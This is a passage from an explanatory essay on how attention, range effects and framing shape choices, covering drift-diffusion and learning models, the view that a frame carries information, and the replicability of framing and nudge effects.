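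The method is easiest to see with invented figures. Suppose that the large box of truffles is worth $40 to a participant and the small box $20, and that the price of the large box rises from $40 to $80. She won't buy it at that price, so the rise should make no difference to whether she buys the small one. But it doubles the range of prices. Somerville lets an attribute's weight equal its range raised to some power, and with that rule the most she will pay for the small box is:

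highest price = 20 × (40 ÷ 80)^γ

If γ is zero, range doesn't matter and the answer is $20. A focuser has a positive γ. A value of 0.25 gives price more weight, which lowers the answer to about $16.80. A relative thinker has a negative γ, and a value of −0.25 raises the answer to about $23.80.

Somerville's results fit relative thinking. When he raised a price in a way that widened the price range, people bought more, which neither standard theory nor focusing can explain. He estimates that the average participant would pay around 17% more for a product after a seemingly irrelevant option is added.

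Bushong and colleagues also found relative thinking when they paid people to count symbols in pictures. Everyone ranked four contracts. Two were the same for all participants, paying $2.20 for 14 pictures and $2.80 for 18. The other two were an obvious best and an obvious worst, which stretched the range of pay from $0.50 to $4.50 for one group and the range of work from 2 pictures to 30 for the other. Work counted for less when its range was wide, with about 54% of that group preferring the shorter of the two shared contracts, compared with about 65% of the group that saw the wide range of pay.

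Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025), in *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, repeated this experiment with somewhat less work and about 400 people in each group. Their shared contracts paid £2.20 for 9 pictures and £2.70 for 12. They also ran two other versions. In one, each contract also included translating numbers into letters and waiting at a screen. The other offered a £0.50 bonus for deciding within 30 seconds. The table gives the share who preferred the contract with less counting. A higher share when the range of work is wide indicates focusing.

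| Version | Wide range of work | Wide range of pay | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and one task | 48.1% | 47.3% | 0.9 |
| Pay and one task, with the 30-second bonus | 59.1% | 49.6% | 9.5 |
| Pay and three tasks | 43.4% | 30.5% | 12.9 |

The simplest version showed no reliable effect in either direction, so it didn't reproduce the earlier result. Both harder versions showed focusing. Bondi and colleagues conclude that people turn to the attributes with the widest ranges when they have too much to consider, an idea that Bushong and colleagues had already suggested. The evidence is stronger for the number of tasks than for time. The gap between the timed and untimed versions had a p-value of 0.08, meaning that a gap at least as large would occur about 8% of the time if the bonus made no difference.

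This would explain some of the disagreement in earlier research, which Bondi and colleagues also review. Studies that found focusing often used payments or work spread over many dates, which gives people many attributes to compare, while Somerville's shoppers had only a product and its price. In one of the studies that found focusing, by Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues (2022), participants agreed to too much overtime when the work was spread over several days and the bonus came all at once. The concentrated bonus raised their willingness to work by 22.4% beyond what ordinary impatience explains. In another, Andersson and colleagues (2021) added options that widened the range of payments on the date when one option paid best, and more people chose that option. The effect shrank when the researchers showed the payments as numbers instead of graphs, or made people wait before answering.

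Complexity can't explain why the two simple counting experiments disagree. Participants in the original study took a median of 19 seconds to decide, compared with 35 in the other, which could mean that they were under more strain. But when Bondi and colleagues hurried their own participants, the results moved further towards focusing. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have differed, or that the heavier workload in the original study may have mattered. Until someone settles this, a shop can't use either theory to predict whether adding an expensive model will make its customers care more or less about price.

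Range may not be the right measure either. Daviet and Webb (2019), in *A Test of Attribute Normalization vis a Double Decoy Effect*, found that adding a decoy within the existing range shifted people's choices, which should not happen if only the range matters. Salience theory has a similar problem with the contracts in Bondi and colleagues' study. Average pay and work were the same in both groups, so a theory based on distance from the average predicts no difference between them, but the longer contracts produced a difference of 12.9 points.

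Decoys may also be less powerful than commonly thought. Castillo confirmed in *The Attraction Effect and Its Explanations* (2020) that an inferior option can draw people towards the option it most resembles, but the effect was about half as large as in earlier reports.

### Looking and choosing

So far, attention has meant the weight of an attribute in a finished decision. Psychologists have also modelled how a decision unfolds from moment to moment as a person's eyes move between the options. In a drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, someone choosing between two things accumulates noisy evidence about which is better, and she chooses when the evidence for one side reaches a threshold. Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010) added the direction of her gaze. If L and R are the values of the left and right options, the evidence in favour of the left one changes at each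 moment as follows:

while she looks left: change = d × (L − φR) + noise

while she looks right: change = d × (φL − R) + noise

Here d sets the speed of the process, and φ is the share of an option's value that counts while she is looking at the other one. Where she looks makes no difference if φ is 1, but if φ is 0, only the option she is looking at counts.

Suppose that the left snack is worth 5, the right one is worth 6, and φ is 0.6. While she looks left, the evidence moves towards the left snack at a rate of 5 − 3.6 = 1.4. While she looks right, it moves towards the right snack at a rate of 6 − 3 = 3. The evidence tends to favour the right snack if she divides her time equally, but it tends to favour the left one, which is worth less, if she spends more than about 68% of the time looking left. Because of noise, she won't always choose the left snack, but she is more likely to choose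 it the more she looks at it.

An option's average attention weight over the whole decision is the share of time she spends looking at it plus φ times the remaining share. If she spends three quarters of the time looking at the left snack, its weight is 0.9 and the right snack's is 0.7, so their perceived values are 4.5 and 4.2.

The reverse happens with things people dislike. If the snacks are worth −5 and −6, looking at the left one makes its drawbacks count in full, so the longer she looks at it, the less likely she is to choose it. A seller who keeps a customer looking at a bad product could therefore lose the sale.

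In *A multiattribute attentional drift diffusion model*, Fisher (2021) extended the model to options with several attributes. He recorded the eye movements of 34 students, who had not eaten for at least four hours, as they made 300 choices between pairs of foods. Each pair combined a food the student liked with one they disliked, such as a chocolate bar and sardines. Afterward, the students had to eat at least three bites of both foods in one of the pairs they had chosen, which gave them a reason to consider the disliked food too. Fisher estimated that, on average, only 60% of an option's value counted while a student was looking at the other option, and only 80% of an attribute's value counted while the student was looking at the other attribute.

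A correlation between looking and choosing could also arise because people look longer at what they already want. The model assumes that the length of each glance depends little on how much the person likes what they see. Fisher says that earlier work on simple choices often supports this, but he cites studies in which value and looking time were related. Researchers have therefore manipulated people's gaze, as Fisher did in a second study. The model also takes the pattern of glances as given, while salience theory is about what draws attention, so the two could work together. For example, a striking price could attract the eyes, and longer looking could then raise its weight.

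### Attention as learning

Attention can also change a choice even when the person gives every fact its proper weight. *Attention Please!* (Gossner, Steiner and Stewart, 2021) models a shopper who doesn't know how good several products are and can study only one at a time. Each look gives her an imperfect signal of that product's value. She buys a product as soon as the evidence for it is strong enough. If she becomes sufficiently convinced that all the products are bad, she leaves without buying, which economists call taking the outside option.

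One proof shows that drawing a shopper's attention to a product can raise its chance of being chosen and never lowers it, whatever the product's real value. The proof represents each product as a deck of face-down cards, each showing a good or a bad signal. Shuffling fixes the order of the cards, so attention can only affect how soon she turns them over. Suppose that two products would both win her approval if she studied them long enough. She buys whichever wins it first, and drawing her attention to one speeds it up and delays the other. If no product would ever win her approval, she buys nothing, whatever she looks at first.

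A simple case shows the size of the effect. Suppose each signal is right two times in three, and she approves a product once its good signals outnumber the bad by two and rejects it once the bad outnumber the good by two. She then approves a good product 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. The table compares how often she chooses the target, one of two products, when she begins with its rival and when something makes her begin with the target. In both cases, she finishes judging the first product before turning to the second.

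| Target | Rival | Free to leave: rival first | Free to leave: target first | Must choose: rival first | Must choose: target first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Good | 4% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Bad | Bad | 16% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Good | Bad | 64% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Good | Good | 16% | 80% | 20% | 80% |

When she is free to leave, starting with the target helps it in every row. A bad product with a good rival sells five times as often. All of its extra sales come from the rival, because the order doesn't affect how often she buys nothing (16% of the time in that row).

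When she must choose one of the two, she can also decide by elimination. If she looks first at a bad product and rejects it, she takes the other one without studying it. Starting with the target cuts its share from 80% to 20% when both products are bad, and raises it from 20% to 80% when both are good. Gossner and colleagues prove more generally that, when she demands very strong evidence before deciding, extra attention helps a good product and harms a bad one. They note that in experiments where people had to pick one of two items, directing attention to an item likewise helped it if people liked it and hurt it if they didn't.

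Experiments that force a choice may therefore be a poor guide to shops, where customers can walk out. The model also assumes that leaving has a known value, and that the customer would rather leave than take a product she has never examined. With three or more products, the result also requires that her impression of the target doesn't affect how she divides her remaining attention among the others. Gossner and colleagues give an example in which this condition fails and an early look at the target cuts its chance of being chosen from 50% to 25% or less.

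Gossner and colleagues extend the result to repeated purchases. They consider a shopper who learns about brands by using them and receives a free sample of one. By any later date, she will on average have chosen that brand at least as often as she would have without the sample. She may look loyal to it when she has only had less experience with the others.

This shopper need not be making a mistake. Gossner and colleagues show that a person who sensibly weighs the time and effort that learning takes can behave this way, given her rules for when to stop. She can still end up with a worse product because someone chose what she looked at first. She would have been better off if that person had pointed her to the good one, but she could not have known this in advance.

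The model also departs from the idea that the facts stay the same. Every product's qualities are fixed and open to inspection, and nobody tells the laptop buyer anything. But when something redirects her attention, she learns more about one product and less about another, so she chooses with different beliefs. If she already knew every score, she would have nothing to learn and the model would predict no change in her choice, though salience theory and focusing theory would still allow one.

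In practice the difference is harder to see, because Gossner and colleagues allow learning to include introspection, such as remembering what a brand tasted like. The people in Conlon's experiment knew what the coins were worth, and reminders still changed their choices. A learning model can explain that result only if recalling a known fact counts as learning. If it does, almost any shift of attention changes a person's information, meaning what she has in mind when she chooses, even if she could already have stated the same facts when asked.

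## The view that a frame is itself information

People learn from what they look at, and they can also learn from the fact that somebody pointed it out. A friend who describes beef as "25% fat" also shows that the fat seemed worth mentioning. Craig McKenzie, Shlomi Sher and their colleagues argue that listeners draw information from a speaker's choice of what to mention, and that this explains many framing effects. If they are right, people in framing experiments often change their choices because they have learned something from the frame.

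### Two kinds of equivalence

Two descriptions are logically equivalent if neither can be true without the other. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that responding differently to two such descriptions is irrational only if they are also information equivalent, meaning that a listener can infer nothing relevant to her choice from which one the speaker uses. Anything relevant she can reasonably infer this way is information leakage.

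In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie argue that a listener can reasonably draw different conclusions from "75% lean" and "25% fat", even though the two descriptions of beef are logically equivalent. An experimenter can't convey the fact without putting it into words, so a participant knows that the beef is 75% lean only because a speaker said "75% lean". Saying that is not equivalent to saying "25% fat", since a speaker could say either without saying the other.

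What a listener should infer depends on how speakers usually choose their words. Suppose they say "lean" more often when beef is leaner than most than when it is fattier. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then implies:

P(leaner than most, given "lean") > P(leaner than most, given "fat")

A shopper who cares about fat and doesn't know how much is normal should therefore think better of the "lean" beef. If she rated both descriptions the same, she would be ignoring evidence.

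### Half full or half empty

McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson's reference-point hypothesis (2003) holds that speakers tend to describe something by the part that has increased, or that is larger than they expected, and that listeners are sensitive to this. English comparatives follow the same pattern, since people say that a child who has grown is "taller", not "less short". According to Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), "75% lean" implies that ground beef is typically less lean, and "25% fat" implies that it is typically less fatty.

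McKenzie and Nelson asked people to describe a 4-ounce cup with water up to the 2-ounce line. According to figures in Joyful Public Speaking's *Is the glass half full or half empty?* (2018), a blog post, 88% called it half full if it had started empty, but only 31% did if it had started full. A listener who thought both starting points equally likely could work backwards from these habits:

after "half full", chance that it started empty = 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.31) ≈ 74%

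after "half empty", chance that it started full = 0.69 ÷ (0.69 + 0.12) ≈ 85%

"Half empty" is the stronger clue because people more often say "full". *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components* (2021), a study from Utrecht University, notes that 76.5% of McKenzie and Nelson's speakers described even a quarter-full glass by how full it was.

Other participants played the listener. They read that Mary had left a glass on her kitchen table and returned to find its contents changed. They then read her description of the glass and said whether it had been full or empty before. The table shows the share who answered "full", as reported by the philosopher Sarah Fisher in *Meaning and framing* (2020).

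| Glass now | Mary says how full it is | Mary says how empty it is |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter full | 35% | 94% |
| Half full | 50% | 80% |
| Three quarters full | 56% | 79% |

Listeners moved in the right direction each time, although the gap in the last row was not statistically significant. But after "half full", they split evenly between the two answers, even though the speakers' habits made an empty start almost three times as likely as a full one. They seem to have used the stronger clue and largely missed the weaker one.

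Sher and McKenzie then tested whether people draw these inferences when nobody asks for them. They gave each participant a full cup of water and an empty one. "Just to get things started", they asked the participant to pour water from one into the other and place either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. Both cups ended up with the same amount of water, but people were more likely to choose the one that had started full if they were asked for a half-empty cup. Questionnaires showed that participants had not guessed the purpose. When Dutch researchers repeated the experiment, 84% of people asked for a half-empty cup chose the one that had started full, and 60% of those asked for a half-full cup chose the one that had started empty.

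A reference point can also be an expectation. In another of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, participants rolled a die with five sides of one colour and one of the other. The researchers had secretly weighted the dice, so the results were often surprising. When black came up three times in six rolls, 83% of participants whose die had one black side reported the number of black results, compared with 36% of those whose die had five.

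Speakers may be unaware of what leads them to choose a frame. In *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?*, Honda, Shirasuna and colleagues (2018) showed Japanese participants a photograph of a nearly empty or nearly full glass, then asked them to describe a picture of a half-full one. After the nearly empty glass, 52% said "half full", compared with 33% after the nearly full one, but nobody who followed this pattern gave the first photograph as a reason. So a speaker's words may reflect only what she last saw, in which case a listener who takes them as a clue about the glass's history will be wrong.

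The clue is also weaker in other settings. The Dutch researchers wrote 16 statements about other subjects, such as the share of healthy fats in supermarket products, and asked readers whether the share had been lower or higher in an earlier year. Readers inferred an increase 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components* adds that speakers mainly name the part that has grown when asked to describe a change. When asked about the current situation, they tend to name the larger part, whether or not it has grown.

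A beef label describes the meat as it is now, and most of the meat is lean. Many speakers would therefore say "75% lean" whatever they thought of the beef, so a listener should infer little from it. She should infer more from "25% fat", because speakers don't usually describe the beef that way.

A speaker's choice of frame can also reveal their opinion of what they are describing. In an earlier experiment, people playing research supervisors gave a team more money if they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than if they read that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie had participants read about either a brilliant research team or an incompetent one with the same success rate, and then describe its record to a manager. Participants were much more likely to report the team's successes if they had read that it was brilliant. A manager who hears about successes can therefore reasonably infer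 that the speaker admires the team. Sher and McKenzie call this an implicit recommendation.

### Does the inference cause the effect?

The cup experiments show that listeners draw inferences from frames, but they don't show whether those inferences change how much listeners like something. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues tested this in 2017 by separating the two steps. One set of participants made the inferences and another set received them (Leong, 2020, *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture*).

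In one group, participants who read that a basketball player "made 40%" of his shots rated him as more valuable than those who read that he "missed 60%". A second group read the same descriptions but estimated how often a typical player scores. Those who read "made" tended to give lower estimates than those who read "missed". Each member of a third group read both figures for the player, along with one of the second group's estimates. They rated him as more valuable if the estimate came from someone who had read "made". Nobody in the third group saw a one-sided description, so the inferences about typical players were enough on their own to reproduce the framing effect.

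In a second experiment, the wording made much less difference to people who knew a lot about basketball, probably because they knew what a typical player scores and didn't need to guess it from the wording. The same participants also evaluated a medical treatment, described as one after which either 85% of patients survive at least five years or 15% die within five years. Here, the wording influenced the basketball experts as much as everyone else, so they were not harder to sway in general.

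The second result has another possible explanation. In Levin and Gaeth's averaging model, a label counts for less when people have other evidence, as they did after tasting the beef. Basketball experts have other evidence because they know how good a 40% record is. The model therefore predicts a smaller effect for them even if they infer nothing from the word "made". Separating the two explanations requires an experiment in which the listener can learn nothing from the speaker's choice of words.

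McKenzie and colleagues extend the argument to cases that don't involve wording. In salience theory, a $30 decoy helps sell the $20 French wine by making the $20 price stand out less. But a shopper who knows little about wine might also infer from the decoy that bottles of this quality usually cost more than $20. Both explanations predict the same sale. People can likewise take a default option as a recommendation from whoever set it.

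### Why the disease problem is harder

Leakage explains the beef study better than the disease problem, where the same wording describes both programmes. Leakage could explain the disease problem's result only if the word "saved" gave people a reason to prefer the certain programme to the gamble, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown this.

Sher and McKenzie have some preliminary evidence for the view that a frame is itself information. Speakers were more likely to describe both programmes in terms of lives saved when told to win support for the certain programme than when told to promote the gamble. But other speakers, who had no such instructions and could word each programme separately, tended to describe the gamble the same way whichever programme they preferred.

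The psychologist David Mandel proposed a different explanation in 2014. People often use a number to mean "at least" that number. Someone who says she has $20 for a taxi, for example, may have more. If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, then between 200 and 600 people survive. If "400 people will die" means at least 400, then no more than 200 survive. Someone who reads the sentences this way has good reason to accept the first programme and reject the second, because the sentences describe different outcomes.

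Mandel found that the framing effect disappeared when he added "exactly" to the numbers, but Fisher notes that other psychologists, including Chick, Reyna and Corbin in 2016, failed to confirm Mandel's results. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that people hear a sure gain or loss of money as a minimum, yet choices about money show similar switches between caution and risk-taking. The "at least" reading may account for some people's answers to the disease problem, but it is unlikely to explain risky-choice framing in general.

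### Preferences with gaps

McKenzie and colleagues' second argument against description invariance is that a rational person's preferences can be incomplete. This argument would apply even if a frame gave the listener no information. Having no preference is different from finding two options exactly equal, because the smallest improvement to either option would break an exact tie. Someone who values a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 has no preference between the hat and $15, and adding a cent to the money doesn't give her one.

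McKenzie and colleagues also describe someone who weights one attribute between two and three times as heavily as another but has no more exact figure in mind. The table shows what three options are worth to her at different weights within that range.

| Scores on the two attributes | First counts 2 times as much | First counts 2.5 times as much | First counts 3 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 15 | 17.5 | 20 |
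| 4 and 6 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| 4 and 7.5 | 15.5 | 17.5 | 19.5 |

The 5-and-5 option beats the 4-and-6 option at every weight she accepts, so choosing the latter because of a frame would be an error. But it beats the 4-and-7.5 option only at weights above 2.5, so her values don't rank those two. If one frame emphasises the first attribute and another emphasises the second, she may choose differently under each without making an error. Raising the 7.5 to 7.6 would not determine which option is better by her values, because the two would then tie at a weight of 2.6, which is still within her range.

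This complicates the idea that attention distorts choices. The laptop buyer who neglected the battery made a mistake because the example gave each attribute a fixed importance, v. If v is a range, there is no correct answer, so a shift of attention can change her choice without making it a mistake.

But choices that are acceptable separately can be harmful in combination. Suppose she owns the 5-and-5 option, and a seller who emphasises the second attribute persuades her to swap it for the 4-and-7.5 option. The seller then emphasises the first attribute and offers her an option that scores 4.9 on both. With a weight of 3 on the first attribute, the new option is worth 19.6 and her current one 19.5, so she swaps again. Each swap is consistent with her values, but she ends up with an option that is worse on both attributes than the one she started with.

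McKenzie and colleagues accept that inconsistent choices can add up to a worse result, as they did in Tversky and Kahneman's paired bets. They suggest that people may avoid this in everyday life by sticking to their earlier choices. That would protect a buyer only if she remembered the original option when the seller made the second offer.

Kahneman and Tversky also defended invariance by arguing that people want to be consistent. They wrote that people who discover their conflicting answers to the disease problem are typically puzzled and wish to obey the principle, but they gave no figures. In 1993, Frisch questioned people who had given different answers to the two versions. In one experiment, 69% of them said that both versions called for the same answer, and in another, 47% did.

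McKenzie and colleagues have since asked people to rate the same beef as "85% lean" and as "15% fat", and 45% gave different ratings. On average, those people considered it slightly reasonable to rate the two differently, while the others considered it unreasonable. Reading arguments for and against invariance did not make people more inclined to accept it. Some may have been defending answers they had just given, and McKenzie and colleagues note that Nielsen and Rehbeck got rather different results with a different approach. But researchers can't assume that everyone who shows a framing effect regards it as a mistake.

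### Seeing a decision in two ways

A person's values can also conflict. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student torn between leaving home to fight the Nazis and staying to support his mother. The student may prefer leaving when he thinks of it as joining the fight, but not when he thinks of it as abandoning her.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues, in the book *Frame It Again* (2020) and a later article, that such a person need not be irrational. He says that when values conflict, a rational person should be able to see the decision in each way and think critically about what these views share and where they differ. Until the student resolves the conflict, his preference may depend on which description he has in mind, and Bermúdez thinks this can reflect a flexibility that rational people need.

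Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, objects that Bermúdez barely considers whether the frames are equivalent. If two descriptions differ in meaning, different responses to them aren't a framing effect, so they can't show whether framing effects are rational. This objection is strong if Bermúdez's examples are meant to vindicate the people in framing experiments. "Joining the fight" and "abandoning his mother" mention different consequences, so they are closer to emphasis framing than to "lean" and "fat".

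The objection is weaker against Bermúdez's advice about hard decisions. The student already knows both consequences, so neither description gives him new information, but he still has to decide how to weigh the consequences. The advice assumes that he considers both descriptions, whereas most people in framing experiments see only one, which somebody else has chosen. McKenzie and colleagues note that Bermúdez does not use his account to explain simple risky-choice framing effects.

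### When the speaker wants something

A listener can have good reasons for responding to frames in general and still lose out when the speaker wants something from her. A frame leaks information only if speakers use different words in different circumstances. A butcher who wants to sell his beef will write "75% lean" whether it is leaner or fattier than most. If every butcher does this, a shopper can learn nothing from the choice of words.

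Suppose that among friends, "lean" is as strong a clue as "half full" was for the cup. A shopper who interprets the butcher's label the same way will raise her estimate of the chance that the beef is leaner than most from 50% to 74%. This habit works well with friends, but here it misleads her, because her estimate should have stayed at 50%.

McKenzie and colleagues argue that it can be a mistake to ignore frames outside the laboratory, because of how speakers choose their words in natural conversation. Their evidence comes mostly from speakers with nothing to gain, such as people describing a cup of water. Sher and McKenzie's test with the disease problem shows that speakers change their wording when they have something to promote. A butcher, for example, may implicitly recommend a product only because he wants to sell it.

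He has even more room to influence her if her preferences are incomplete. If her values don't rank two cuts of meat, she makes no error by choosing the one he emphasises, but he can emphasise whichever earns him more. Printing both percentages on the label would stop him from choosing between "lean" and "fat", but she still wouldn't know whether 25% is a lot of fat. The basketball experiments suggest that telling her how much fat similar beef contains would help more, because she wouldn't have to guess it from his choice of words.

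## The view that the effects are small and fragile

Sceptics argue that framing effects are small and fragile because later studies often find smaller effects, people who hear both sides of an argument are harder to sway, and journals prefer to publish studies that find an effect. They are only partly right about the disease problem.

### How many people change their choice

Researchers usually report the size of a framing effect as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of scores within a group. This puts experiments that measured different things on one scale, but it doesn't show how many people changed their choice. Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, makes it easier to picture by first turning d into a correlation:

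r = d ÷ √(d² + 4)

If the two groups' choices average out to an even split, r is the difference between the shares of each group that take the sure option. A d of 0.60 gives an r of about 0.29, so roughly 64% of people take the sure option under one wording and 36% under the other. If nobody responds to the wording in the opposite direction, about 36% of people would take the sure option under both wordings, 36% would gamble under both, and the remaining 28% would switch.

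This is a stricter count than Kühberger's. He says that the roughly 75% of Tversky and Kahneman's students who chose the more popular option under each wording showed the effect. But many of them would have chosen the same option under the other wording. Going by the original figures of 72% and 22%, only about half would have switched.

The table applies the formula to several estimates. Most come from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies.

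| Estimate | d | Approximate gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original disease problem, 1981 | 1.13 | 49 |
| Risky-choice framing, Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis | 0.31 | 15 |
| Risky-choice framing, Steiger and Kühberger's 2018 meta-analysis | 0.52 | 25 |
| Disease problem, repeated at 36 sites | 0.60 | 29 |
| Persuasive messages stressing gains or losses | 0.10 | 5 |

The best evidence on the disease problem comes from the 2014 Many Labs project, described in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* by Klein, Ratliff and colleagues. Teams in several countries gave the same computer-based questions to 36 samples, and 6,271 people answered the disease problem. The effect was about half as large as in the original experiment, but it was statistically significant in 86% of the samples and varied no more between sites than expected by chance. The project reported every sample, so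 a preference for positive results can't explain the finding. Kühberger also cites a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries that found an effect of almost the same size.

Steiger and Kühberger adjusted their estimate for publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish positive results and leave out the rest. Such corrections normally lower an estimate, but theirs raised it, which Kühberger takes as a sign that this field has no such bias.

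The original experiment overstated the effect, but a gap of more than 20 points is not small, and an effect that appears in dozens of countries is not fragile in the usual sense. It does depend heavily on the details of the task. Steiger and Kühberger found effects ranging from 0.16 to 0.91, depending on the experiment's design. When James Druckman described the sure programme by both of its results in 2001, saying that 200 people would be saved and 400 would die, the framing effect disappeared.

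The order in which people think of reasons also matters. According to query theory, people choose by asking themselves questions in sequence, such as why to take the sure option and then why to gamble, and they think of more reasons in answer to the earlier questions. A frame can influence which question comes first. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) covers choices about risk and about money now or later. It reports that changing the order in which people consider their reasons reduces the framing effect from a d of 0.92 to 0.39, or from about 42 points to 19. This supports the sceptics, since a simple prompt removes more than half of the effect, but it also supports the view that attention causes much of the effect.

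The evidence for other kinds of framing is weaker. Piñon and Gambara (2005), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Framming Effect*, pooled 51 studies from 1997 to 2003 and found an average d of 0.26 for attribute framing, such as "lean" versus "fat" labels. McDonald (2021) reports a larger average of 0.50 for positive and negative descriptions in moral judgments, though with signs of publication bias.

The estimates for goal framing, as in appeals to wear seatbelts, have changed the most. Piñon and Gambara put its effect at 0.44, but larger reviews of persuasive messages put it at about 0.10. The smaller estimate casts doubt on the textbook claim that warnings about what people could lose work better. *In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety* (2022) describes an experiment with 15,929 people in 84 countries. Some read that following health advice could protect them and others,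 while the rest read that ignoring it could endanger them. The warnings made people more anxious but had little or no effect on what they intended to do.

Research on food shows a similar split. Kühberger describes a meta-analysis of 25 studies in which positive wording had a large effect on people's attitudes to food (d = 0.82) but almost none on their intentions (d = 0.05). A shopper may think better of the "lean" beef and still buy what she had planned to.

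### When the other side replies

Most framing experiments show each person only one frame, but in politics, a campaign that stresses one consideration usually has opponents who stress another. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault tested the effect of competing frames in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004). In one experiment, they asked people whether to let a hate group hold a political rally. When the question began with the importance of free speech, 85% were in favour, compared with only 45% when it began with the risk of violence. Other participants heard both considerations, and their answers depended more on which of the two they valued.

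Attention weights could explain this. Suppose Anna gives free speech 6 points in favour of the rally and the risk of violence 5 points against it, while Ben gives free speech 5 and the risk of violence 6. Each knows about both considerations, but gives a consideration only half its full weight if nobody mentions it.

| | Hears about free speech | Hears about violence | Hears about both |
|---|---|---|---|
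| Anna | 6 − 2.5 = 3.5 | 3 − 5 = −2 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| Ben | 5 − 3 = 2 | 2.5 − 6 = −3.5 | 5 − 6 = −1 |

When Anna and Ben hear only one frame, they agree with each other, and whoever chose the frame decides what they agree on. When they hear both, Anna supports the rally and Ben opposes it, as they would after considering everything fully.

The two frames cancel out here because each has the same effect on attention. Dennis Chong and Druckman showed in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007) that opposing frames often have unequal effects. They had one group of people rate the strength of arguments about a proposal to limit urban growth, then tested those arguments on others. Protecting open space was a strong argument for the limits, and higher housing costs were a strong argument against them. Two strong arguments on opposite sides roughly cancelled out, but a strong argument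 still changed opinions when paired with a weak one. Repeating a weak argument did little to help it. Competition therefore weakens framing effects without eliminating them, and it favours the side whose argument people find more compelling, which may not be the side with the better case.

Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled 138 experiments on political framing. Frames had medium-sized effects on people's attitudes and emotions, but small effects in the more realistic studies where frames competed, and negligible effects on behaviour. Amsalem and Zoizner conclude that citizens are more competent than some scholars believe. The result for behaviour alone doesn't show this, because someone may change her mind about a policy and have no occasion to act on it. The result for competing frames is better evidence, since it shows people holding to their views when they hear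 more than one side.

Even the effects on attitudes may come partly from information, since a voter who hears about the risk of violence may be learning that violence is likely. Thomas Leeper and Rune Slothuus argue in a working paper, *Can Citizens Be Framed?* (2015), that information changes opinions more than emphasis does.

The sceptics' argument is harder to apply to shops, because shoppers rarely hear both sides. A politician's opponents gain votes by answering him, but in Gabaix and Laibson's model, a rival that explains the true cost of printer ink loses money by doing so. No one adds "25% fat" to a butcher's "75% lean" label. Flusberg and colleagues point out that people can always reframe an issue for themselves, but a hurried shopper must first notice that the description is one-sided.

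### What the journals leave out

The fiercest dispute about publication bias concerns nudges, which change how a choice is presented while leaving every option open and barely changing what each one costs. Governments have used them to encourage people to pay taxes on time, save for retirement and get vaccinated. In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and three co-authors pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average d of 0.43, or about 21 percentage points.

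Publication bias can inflate such an average even if every published study is honest. Suppose that 20% of people normally take up some offer and that a new letter raises this to 22%. A researcher who sends each version to 200 people will usually get an estimate several points too high or too low, and the result will be statistically significant only if the measured gap is about 8 points or more. If journals print only significant results, every increase they report will be at least four times the true effect. With 20,000 people in each group, a gap of 0.8 points would be significant, so nearly every trial would detect the effect and the published average would be close to the truth.

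In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data collected by Mertens and her co-authors. Some of their models estimate how much more likely a study is to be published if it has a particular kind of result. Others check whether less precise studies report larger effects, as they do in the example of the letter. Averaging over these models reduced the estimated effect from 0.43 to 0.04.

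Maier and colleagues' analysis left open whether the true average effect was zero, since the data were about equally likely either way. Their title is easy to misread as a claim that nudges have no effect. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.11 and the data favoured an effect by about three to one. They also wrote that some nudges might work even where the average is zero.

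Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) raises a more basic objection. The correction models assume that true effects follow a bell curve, with as many above the average as below it. About 91% of the 447 published effects were positive, bunched just above zero with a long tail of large effects, so the models place the centre of the curve near zero. This implies that researchers found many harmful or counterproductive nudges and never published them. Another possibility is that most nudges do very little, a few do a lot, and hardly any backfire. The published data can't show which is true.

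Replication Index estimates that the average effect among nudges with a positive true effect is between 0.26 and 0.44, depending on the model. A government can't use this average to predict the effect of a new nudge, because nobody knows in advance whether it will be one of those that work.

Complete records avoid this problem. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares nudge trials from academic journals with every trial that two of the largest nudge units in the United States had run, whether or not the trial had worked.

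| | Average increase in take-up (percentage points) | Increase relative to the starting level |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in academic journals | 8.7 | 33.4% |
| All trials by the two nudge units | 1.4 | 8.0% |

The whole dataset covers 126 trials and 23 million people. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the difference between the two averages. Most of the rest arises because the academics and the nudge units tried different kinds of nudge. DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to predict the nudge units' results. Most forecasters guessed too high, but people who worked with nudges were almost exactly right.

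An average of 1.4 points is much smaller than the effects reported in journals, but it is clearly above zero. It is also more trustworthy than any of the corrected estimates, because it doesn't depend on guesses about missing results. It may understate the effects of other nudges, since government units mostly rewrite letters and emails.

Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about climate policy. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, they also adjusted for publication bias and reached the conclusion stated in the title.

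### Which nudges work through attention

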